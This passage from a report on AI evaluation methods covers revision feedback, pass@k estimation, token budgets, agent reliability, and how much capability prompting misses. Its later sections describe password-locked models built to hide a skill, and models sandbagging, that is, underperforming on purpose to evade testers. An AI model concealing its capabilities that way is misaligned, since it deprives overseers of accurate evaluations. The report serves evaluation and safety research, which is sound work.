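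| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The two strongest models almost always succeeded, so the problem has nearly disappeared for frontier models on tasks this mechanical. Among the other models, size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B did far better on exact length than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many weights.

To test whether Llama did better because it had started with better drafts, Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave pairs of models the same drafts for 240 exact-length cases. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, another small model, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%. Llama led by at least 42 percentage points in all six comparisons, and it did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

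The researchers also held a text fixed and varied how many words the feedback asked the model to add or remove. Each model responded in its own consistent way. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a median change of zero for requests ranging from deleting 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B could delete too much and add too little. Neither larger model size nor instruction tuning reliably brought edits closer to the requested number, although tuning helped Llama.

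### Error messages in long tasks

An agent on a long task gets feedback at almost every step, but much of it is about whether the code runs. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that running code did little to help program-repair agents find the faulty file. Some of the output reported only a missing module, a timeout or "All tests passed". When agents revised after a test run, the test result often did not lead them to a correct fix.

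*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested models that see images and control robots by writing code. Error messages helped the models write code that ran, but not choose movements that completed the task. On CALVIN, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, 65 runs contained a code error. In 62 of them the model later got its code to run, but it finished the task in only three. Another 30 runs had no code errors, and 24 of those also failed.

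More rounds can also use more tokens without improving the result. In one search for a plant, Gemini 4 used 1.95 million tokens over 73 rounds, repeatedly reported that it had found no plant, and never completed the task.

### Too many rounds

Each round of repair can break something that worked, as in the fixed-and-spoiled formula, and later rounds tend to help less. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites FeedbackEval, a study of code repair that found diminishing gains over repeated rounds.

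Models also get stuck and repeat earlier drafts. Depending on the type of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs in the exact-feedback experiment contained a draft identical to an earlier one. Among exact-length runs still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after Jiang, Liu and colleagues adjusted for how far the current draft was from the target.

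The old drafts in the prompt might cause the repetition, since a model can copy from them. To test this, the researchers took runs that had begun to repeat and deleted everything except the task, the current draft and its feedback. The rate of new drafts at the next step rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, by 10.8 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5.0 points to 8.3% for GLM. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse.

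Discarding the draft as well may work better. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied 252 failed attempts by programs that control robots. The share of failures fixed was 45 percentage points lower when the model reflected on the failure and repaired its program than when it wrote a new one from scratch. In the main experiment, feedback for the wrong category of failure worked about as well as feedback for the right one (a difference of 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 6). But concise feedback suited to the task did better than instructions with no content, so a new attempt can still make use of feedback on the last one.

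## Several attempts and the pass@k score

A model can start over after a failed answer instead of repairing it. Each independent attempt begins from the same prompt, and the model does not see its earlier answers.

The same ten attempts can get very different scores depending on whether the tester requires just one of them to be right or all ten.

### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task is correct. A tester could measure pass@10 by running ten attempts at each task and counting the tasks with a success, but *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on a programming benchmark, notes that this gives results with high variance. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed running more attempts than k. If c of n attempts at a task are correct, the estimate is

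$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

$\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of batches of k attempts that contain no success.

Suppose a model attempts a task 20 times and succeeds twice. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20 attempts, and 43,758 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@10 is 1 − 43,758/184,756, or about 76%.

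A simpler calculation gives a lower figure. Two successes in 20 attempts suggest a success rate of 10%. A model with that rate would fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, so pass@10 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This is equivalent to drawing ten times from the 20 attempts and putting each one back, so the same failure can be drawn more than once. Ten different attempts make up half of the 20 and are more likely to include at least one of the two successes.

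The 65% would be exact if the tester knew the true rate was 10%, but the tester knows only the number of successes, which varies from test to test. The table shows what happens when many testers each run 20 attempts with a model whose true success rate is 10%.

| Successes in 20 attempts | How often this happens | Chen's estimate of pass@10 | Simpler estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
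| 1 | 27% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 29% | 76% | 65% |
| 3 | 19% | 89% | 80% |
| 4 | 9% | 96% | 89% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 98% or more | 94% or more |
| Average over all tests | | 65% | 57% |

Chen's estimates average out to the true value, while those from the simpler formula are too low on average. With the simpler formula, getting one success instead of two lowers the estimate by 25 points, but getting three instead of two raises it by only 15, so bad luck lowers the average more than good luck raises it. Chen's estimates are higher for every number of successes above zero, by just enough to cancel this effect.

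A single task still gives a very uncertain estimate, so testers average over many tasks, but they must apply the formula to each task first. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists results for Codex-12B, an early OpenAI programming model, on the short Python problems of HumanEval. Codex scored 28.8% at pass@1, 46.8% at pass@10 and 72.3% at pass@100. With a 28.8% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, it would have scored about 97% at pass@10. The actual score was about half that because some problems were easy for Codex and others were almost out of reach, and ten attempts barely raise the score on either kind.

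### What a 10% success rate is worth

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly and answers it ten times.

| What counts as success | Chance of success | Whom the figure suits |
|---|---|---|
| At least one answer is right (pass@10) | 65% | An attacker who can check every result |
| The first answer that an imperfect verifier accepts is right | 46% | A programmer with imperfect tests |
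| The most common answer is right | Under 0.1% to about 30% | A user who cannot check answers |
| All ten answers are right | One in ten billion | An operator who needs reliability |

Someone trying to break into a computer system can see whether an attempt has worked and needs only one success. Pass@10 is the right figure for that person if failed attempts take few resources and don't set off an alarm.

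A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects answers, such as a set of tests or another model. A perfect verifier would find a right answer whenever the attempts included one, so it would also reach 65%. The 46% in the table assumes a verifier that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Wrong answers are nine times as common as right ones, so they make up almost half of what this verifier accepts. Someone who takes the first accepted answer gets a right one 46% of the time, a wrong one 42% and nothing 12%.

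A user without a verifier can take the most common answer. This is called majority voting, even though the winner may have less than half the votes. If the wrong answers are all different, the right one wins if it appears at least twice, and the vote succeeds about 30% of the time. If the wrong answers are all the same, that answer nearly always wins.

Voting is more useful when the model is usually right. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, a vote over nine answers raised GPT-3.5's score on school word problems by about 12 points.

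An operator whose agent issues refunds without supervision needs every attempt to succeed. A 90% success rate gives only a 35% chance of ten successes in a row, and a 99% rate gives 90%. Chen's way of counting also applies here. If 18 of 20 attempts succeed, the chance that ten chosen at random from the 20 all succeeded is 43,758/184,756, or 24%. Meincke and colleagues' all-100 rule was a stricter version of this standard.

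The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to choose among pass@k, a majority vote and an average based on what they want to measure, and to document the choice.

### From 250 attempts to larger budgets

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how far repeated attempts could raise pass@k. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Across several models and tasks, the share of problems solved at least once kept growing as the number of attempts rose by a factor of 10,000, often by a similar amount for each tenfold increase.

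Brown and colleagues point out that these gains improve results in practice when a program can check the answers, as with code and formal proofs. A programmer without adequate tests would have 250 proposed fixes and no good way to choose among them. Models have since become much better at first attempts, as GPT-5.6's results without tests showed in Tao and colleagues' experiment.

Brown's 250 attempts used about 250 times as much computation as a single attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. It tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table gives averages over the six models at the largest budget for each benchmark.

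| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |

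Ten attempts helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only has to answer a question, probably because a short attempt is long enough for that. Fixing software takes many steps, and each of ten attempts gets only a tenth of the tokens, so it may run out before it finishes. Ten attempts scored higher than one on Humanity's Last Exam once the total reached about 219,000 tokens, compared with at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

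Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the test had only 12 problems. Pass@10 could fall below pass@1 only because each of the ten attempts had fewer tokens than the single long attempt.

Even the single-attempt figures are generous, because a model could submit many answers within one attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the attempts, the model also received feedback on whether each submission was correct.

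In a separate analysis of the attempts without that feedback, McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that a language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions. The researchers did not test voting, because tasks like these have no general rule for deciding when two answers agree.

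The token limit on each attempt can matter as much as the number of attempts. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on private tests of models' cybersecurity skills. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of the same size costs more than the last.

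AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, the estimated horizon in cybersecurity rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. When AISI described this set of tasks in May 2026, the longest was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure seems to be an extrapolation.

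Progress also appeared faster with a larger token budget. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

A larger token budget doesn't help on every kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, and that HealthBench scores hardly improved once the budget passed 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points on average, with large differences between models. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

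The cost of a success matters to an attacker as well as its probability. Irregular, a company that ran some of the March tests with AISI, proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $100. In the tests, this figure fell as the budget grew and then rose, as AISI had expected, because any further spending on a run is wasted once the model has made a fatal mistake.

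### Success on every attempt

Two agents with the same average can be very different to work with:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

An operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it always fails. The second agent has a much higher pass@5 score, but it could fail on any attempt at any task.

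Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured where real agents fall between these extremes. They ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web searches and files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that earlier work had found free of errors.

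Their measure of consistency averages $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent that solves the same tasks in every run would score 1 overall.

Consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, even though the researchers removed the main source of randomness where they could by setting the temperature to zero. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. A broader reliability score, which also covers rephrased instructions and the accuracy of a model's stated confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

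An agent that fails every task every time would get a perfect consistency score, so an operator also needs to know the success rate. The results come from only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each.

McFadyen's team reported more progress. On every benchmark in their analysis except HealthBench, newer models solved the tasks within their reach in a larger share of attempts. The two findings are compatible, because a model that goes from solving a task in one run out of five to solving it in three succeeds more often but becomes less consistent by Rabanser's measure (its score on the task falls from 0.36 to 0.04). McFadyen's team also gave models large budgets and allowed repeated submissions, so a model had time to recover from a bad start.

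How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant, since a person reviews its output, but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same researchers asked NIST, the US standards agency, to warn testers against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability, because one success may be luck.

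### Lucky guesses and weak checkers

Pass@k measures capability fairly when luck is very unlikely to produce a right answer and the checker rarely accepts a wrong one. If one of a model's 250 proposed fixes repairs a real bug and passes thorough tests, the model can produce that fix, since random edits would almost never work. Any claim about this capability must still state that the model had 250 attempts, and the result is useful in practice only to someone who could identify the successful fix.

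Multiple-choice questions fail the first condition. With four options, random guessing has a pass@10 of 94%. McFadyen's team removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent attempts solved it. If each attempt has a 2% chance of a lucky answer, five attempts have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one, but only a 0.4% chance of producing two or more. The rule would not be enough for a four-option test, where guessing gives two or more right answers in five attempts 37% of the time.

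A weak checker has a similar effect. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that scores based on running code depend heavily on the quality of the tests. If a checker wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability $q$, a model that never succeeds will still appear to succeed at least once in N attempts with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With $q$ at 5%, this is 40% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

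McFadyen and colleagues checked for this problem because GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, had graded two of their benchmarks. They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 regrade a sample and, where the two agreed, took their grade as correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o mini had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, false acceptances could add at most 0.5 points to pass@10, far less than the 19-point gain from ten attempts. It had also rejected 22 of 184 right answers, so the reported scores were probably a little too low.

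The HealthBench grades were much noisier. Where the stronger judges roughly agreed, GPT-4o mini's score was more than 0.2 too high (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 17% of answers and more than 0.2 too low for 18%. The researchers' argument that such errors cancel out holds for an average but not for pass@10, which needs only one attempt above the pass mark. A single score that is too high can turn a failed task into a success, while a score that is too low often makes no difference because another attempt passes. Some of HealthBench's 28-point gain from ten attempts may therefore come from grading noise.

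## How far prompting can fall short of what a model can do

Testers can credit a model with an ability it lacks if it makes a lucky guess or a weak checker accepts a wrong answer. They can also miss an ability it has, because a model that fails with fifty prompts might still succeed with another.

To measure how much an elicitation method misses, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. They can create one by deliberately hiding a skill that a model has.

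### Models with a hidden skill

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a capability if some prompt gets it to do the task well without itself supplying the capability. The capability is hidden from testers if such a prompt exists but they don't know it.

Few natural examples are known, which makes hidden capabilities hard to study. (In one, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.) Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built password-locked models, which do a task well only when the prompt contains a password:

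1. They collected good answers to a set of problems, and poor answers that imitated a much weaker model.
2. They trained a capable model to give good answers when the password appeared before and after the problem, and poor answers otherwise.
3. They measured the model's score with the password, which gave them a known ceiling.
4. They tried to bring the score back up to that ceiling without using the password.

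The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most training prompts without it contained a decoy, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model learned to respond to one particular sentence.

| Task | Capable model | Weaker model | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,837 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | 12,500 |
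| Explaining the fault in a program | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,726 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 |

The hidden performance was recovered mainly by fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers. On the three tasks that require a long answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single letter gives the model much less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

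A model can't learn to program from a single program, so the demonstration must have shown it which of its two behaviours to use, much as examples seem to identify a task in the Bayesian account.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Llama-7B's demonstrations contained many mistakes. They raised the locked models above Llama's own score but often left them far below the ceiling, no matter how many the researchers used. Developers may face this problem when they have no expert answers to train on. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

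Demonstrations from one part of a task usually unlocked the rest. In mathematics, demonstrations on problems of one type or difficulty were enough to unlock the others. When a model's programming and mathematics skills were both locked, demonstrations of either skill helped unlock the other, even if the two had different passwords.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which can be used when testers have no good answers to train on but can recognise one. In one version, they trained the model for 50 rounds, each time on the best 64 of the 640 solutions it wrote. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and fault-finding, but only if the model already got enough answers right without the password. In mathematics, the model that imitated Pythia-1B produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

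The experiment provides much less evidence about exemplars. The MMLU prompt always included one exemplar with a correct answer, and the locked model still answered badly because it was trained to. Greenblatt and colleagues cite this as a case where fine-tuning is enough but few-shot prompting is not. But they compared one exemplar with a few hundred training examples, and had locked the model against that same prompt. A fairer test would put the same few hundred examples in the prompt.

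They also warn that their models are poorly suited to testing prompting methods. They made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompts, so a different prompt might have opened the locks too.

### Whether artificial locks resemble natural ones

A skill that researchers hide on purpose may be easier to recover than one that a model fails to show for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues raise three versions of this objection.

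- The password lock can be a simple rule, while a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways.
- The poor answers in the experiment imitated good ones, so they contained some correct work for reinforcement learning to build on. A real model's poor answers may contain none.
- The researchers had trained the models to do the tasks well when given the password, which may have kept the skill close to the surface.

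The third point matters in the programming task because GPT-4 wrote both the solutions from which the model had learned its good behaviour and the demonstrations that elicited it. The demonstrations therefore resembled answers the model already knew how to write. In mathematics, the good answers came from DeepSeek's model and the demonstrations from GPT-4, yet prompting with a few demonstrations still worked.

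The locks also seem to have been slightly fragile. On two of the four tasks, even training on the weaker model's poor answers raised the score a little, though much less than training on good demonstrations did.

To test whether a deeper lock would resist removal, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks (18 million weights) to apply a chain of simple functions to four digits. Some networks learned the full skill first and were then locked by fine-tuning, as in the main experiment. Others had the lock from the start of training. The second group could still be unlocked with a small number of demonstrations, though it needed two to four times as much data as the first.

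Another variation used the language of the problem in place of the password. The model solved mathematics problems well in English but badly when they were in Spanish and used a different notation. A few correct Spanish solutions removed most of the gap. This is closer to a natural failure, since a model could easily do worse in one language than another without anyone planning it.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, where Greenblatt and Roger also work, gives a more general reply to the objection. If a model does badly because of a simple disposition, such as avoiding a certain kind of task, a few training examples should remove that disposition, whatever its origin. Refusals of harmful requests, for example, disappear after very little training. Experiments with several kinds of lock would strengthen this argument.

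The essay also notes that in experiments of this kind, researchers can check an elicitation method only against the best performance they already know how to elicit. If a model has an ability that no known method brings out, they can't build a test that would detect the shortfall.

Greenblatt and colleagues knew how well their models performed with the password, so they could be confident that fine-tuning had recovered an existing skill. Improvement in an ordinary model is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning on a few hundred examples may have revealed a skill, taught one, or done some of both.

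### The shortfall measured in training compute

Locked models show that a large shortfall is possible, but not how large it usually is. Results from ordinary tests are hard to combine, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge quiz may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

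$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used to train the model, and $C'$ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the method. A gain of 5 means the method helped as much as using five times the training compute would have.

All versions of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their number of weights. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the version with 6.7 billion weights did better with examples in its prompt than the version with 175 billion did without them. The examples therefore helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the same small version with examples beat a version with 13 billion weights without them, a gain equivalent to about twice the training compute.

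Davidson and colleagues did this for many methods, using results from other papers. Some of their estimates show how prompting compares with other kinds of elicitation:

| Kind of method | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Exemplars | About 2 to more than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting | Exemplars with written-out reasoning | About 9 on two sets of word problems, less on other mathematics | Up to 10 times |
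| Tools | Training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | None to more than 20 | The same |
| Tools | Training to use a web browser | More than 13 | The same |
| Scaffolding | An agent called LATS that tries, tests and compares different steps | More than 10 in programming | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 in mathematics | 200 times |

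The gains from prompting are as large as many of the other gains, but the individual figures are unreliable. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their method does well. The estimate for written-out reasoning used the largest PaLM model as a comparison, which was easier to beat because it had trained on too little text for its size. A second estimate, using newer models, was lower.

A large gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on a particular test. This may explain part of the SuperGLUE figure. If GPT-3 lost points without exemplars because the prompt didn't make the answer format clear, a larger model might have lost them too.

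One of the highest estimates shows how little data can lie behind these numbers. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, LATS scored 71 and an earlier scaffold scored 32, a difference of 39 points. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points on the same test, and outside estimates put its training compute at about ten times as much. If every tenfold increase in compute added 15 points, then 39 points would be worth

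$$10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

times the compute. The calculation extends a straight line through only two models, and Davidson and colleagues call the result very uncertain.

The gains from different methods can't simply be multiplied. At best, exemplars and a verifier each improve performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26 times, but using both would probably not match a 676-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several methods improve the same task, though they had too little data to measure them.

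The AI Security Institute says elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times the training compute would. This figure probably comes from Davidson's summary rather than a separate estimate. The institute attributes it to unnamed research, and the numbers match the summary, in which most methods were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute and some to more than 20 times. If Davidson's summary is the source, the institute has turned two minimums into a range. The institute's list of elicitation methods also includes tools, scaffolds and groups of models that debate one another, so a tester can't tell from the figure how much a better prompt alone would add.

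The 2023 estimates for prompting are probably too high for current models, since exemplars and "Let's think step by step" help many newer models much less than they helped early ones. Tools still make a large difference, and so do token budgets, as the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests showed. A tester who only rewords the prompt is now likely to miss more capability because the model lacks tools or tokens than because the prompt is poorly worded.

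### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

No tester can try every method, so it helps to know which failures a determined user could easily fix. METR, a testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals, published guidelines in 2024 that sort failures by how easy they are to correct. Under these guidelines, the tester first gives the model basic fine-tuning, good tools and a scaffold, then improves the setup on one set of tasks and measures the result on another.

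| Class of failure | Meaning | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix would remove it on almost any task | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Correct it |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix it on the practice tasks |
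| Trade-off | A fix for one task could do harm on another | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either correct it, or fix it on the practice tasks and leave whatever remains |

The guidelines give a test for spurious failures of disposition, such as bad habits. An attentive person with no knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct the failure, and it should keep recurring in the same direction. One added instruction might correct an agent that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but no simple instruction will correct one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates their difficulty.

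Several failures described earlier would count as spurious, such as Claude Opus 4.8's refusals to write code as a librarian and the hash signs missing from Qwen2.5-7B's answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's difficulty finding faults in its own answers looks more like a real failure.

The guidelines allow three ways to correct a spurious failure: fix the cause and run the task again, repair the problem and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. The choice can change the score considerably. Suppose that in 100 runs a model succeeds 40 times, refuses at the first step 25 times and makes reasoning errors 35 times. Counting the refusals as successes raises its score from 40% to 65%. If the tester instead stops the refusals and the model then succeeds in those 25 runs at the same rate as in the other 75, it gains about 13 successes and scores 53%.

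If a model refuses at the first step, a new run gives a better estimate of what it can do, because the refused run doesn't show whether it could have finished. Counting the run as a success makes more sense when the model did the work and only the format was wrong.

Under METR's guidelines, testers may stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and the five main causes of failure on the practice tasks, if new kinds of failure keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to prove them wrong. The guidelines also suggest trying the procedure on a password-locked model, whose true capability is known.

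METR presented all this as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the three classes are distinct and behave as expected.

Whether testers call a failure spurious or real also depends on what they know at the time. A tester who had never heard of "Let's think step by step" would probably have called most of text-davinci-002's mistakes on school word problems real, but adding that sentence to the prompt removed many of them.

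### How much effort is enough

Testers can match their elicitation to what the people they are worried about could manage. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. A person who can't tell a good answer from a bad one will get less from a model than an expert using the same prompts.

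*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that testers decide and record in advance how much effort corresponds to each level of skill, and that they give the model hints representing what the user already knows. Suppose a skilled programmer needs help with only one step of an attack. If the model fails at an earlier step that the programmer could do alone, an ordinary test records a failure even though the model could have supplied the missing help. For organised groups, the paper suggests tests in which several people divide the work over many sessions.

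Developers can adopt this standard without saying much about what it requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 75% on this point because the framework tied elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers and named some techniques. To explain why those techniques were enough, the framework would also have needed to state the resources it assumed attackers had. It could have stated how much computation went into fine-tuning, too.

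The other answer is to look for an upper bound by putting in more effort than any likely attacker would. Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative, because the same effort could do more for safety elsewhere. They also note that there will always be some further way to improve a model's score.

Redwood Research's essay argues that a team of testers can sometimes stand in for all the attackers of a certain kind. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and are probably more skilled. The same team can't match everyone who experiments with a model in public, but it can read the methods they publish and repeat its tests as those methods improve. This works best while the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can restrict access if a new result is worrying, because the developer can't take back the weights once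 they are public.

Matching users' skill also does not account for what a model might do on its own. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem because a model may behave differently in real use than in the test. It may even have done badly in the test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a larger team of prompt writers may not detect this. The experiments with locked models are more relevant here, since they show that fine-tuning can recover a skill even when the model has learned not to show it.

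The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines the two standards. The European Commission released the voluntary code in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the abilities of potential attackers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The methods must also minimise the risk that the test underestimates the model or that the model deceives the testers.

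Testing a model with state-of-the-art elicitation would overstate the danger from amateurs, because it goes well beyond what they could do. A well-funded government might have better methods than the published state of the art, in which case the same test would understate the danger it poses.

Developers can also leave a safety margin for elicitation methods they haven't used. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measurement of dangerous capability as a lower bound and introducing safeguards before a model reaches the level that would cause concern. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only 10% of attempts, and counted the threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. How large the margin should be depends on how much future methods will add, and estimates of that are as rough as those of compute-equivalent gains.

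## How prompting can overstate what a model can do

A tester who tries fifty prompts is less likely to miss an ability than one who tries a single prompt, but also has fifty chances to get a lucky score. Testers can also overrate a model when a prompt contains part of the answer, when the model gets better prompts than its rival, or when a scoring program gives credit for cheating.

### The best score out of ten

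Suppose a tester writes ten equally good prompts. With any of them, the model would get 60% right over an unlimited supply of questions. The tester scores each prompt on 200 questions and reports the highest score. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 200}$, or about 3.5 points, so the ten scores will differ and the highest will nearly always be above 60%. On average it will be too high by

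$$\text{excess} = c_k \times s$$

Here $s$ is the standard error and $c_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws $c_k$ is 1.54, so the best of the ten scores averages about 65.3%.

This calculation assumes the ten errors are independent, but testers normally give every prompt the same questions. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, and choosing the highest doesn't add to that shared luck. The excess comes only from luck that differs between prompts, so $s$ should include only that luck.

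How much this shrinks the excess depends on the model. A model that solves the same 60% of questions under every prompt gets ten identical scores, so the excess is zero. In an intermediate case, a model has a 90% chance of solving each of three fifths of the questions and a 15% chance of solving each of the rest, so it also averages 60%. The part of its standard error that differs between prompts is 2.3 points.

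| Prompts tried | Average excess, independent errors | Average excess, shared easy and hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 5.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 40 | 7.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 8.7 points | 5.7 points |

The shared luck still affects the reported score, and trying more prompts won't reveal it. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. An unusually easy set causes an error only if the tester wants to know generalized accuracy.

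Prompts usually differ in quality, so the highest-scoring prompt is probably better than average as well as lucky. A tester can't tell from the score alone how much is due to quality and how much to luck. This matters most in comparisons between methods. If a researcher tries 40 wordings of a new method and one wording of the old, the new method could appear to be 5 to 7.5 points better even if the two are equally good.

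### Prompts chosen with data that users lack

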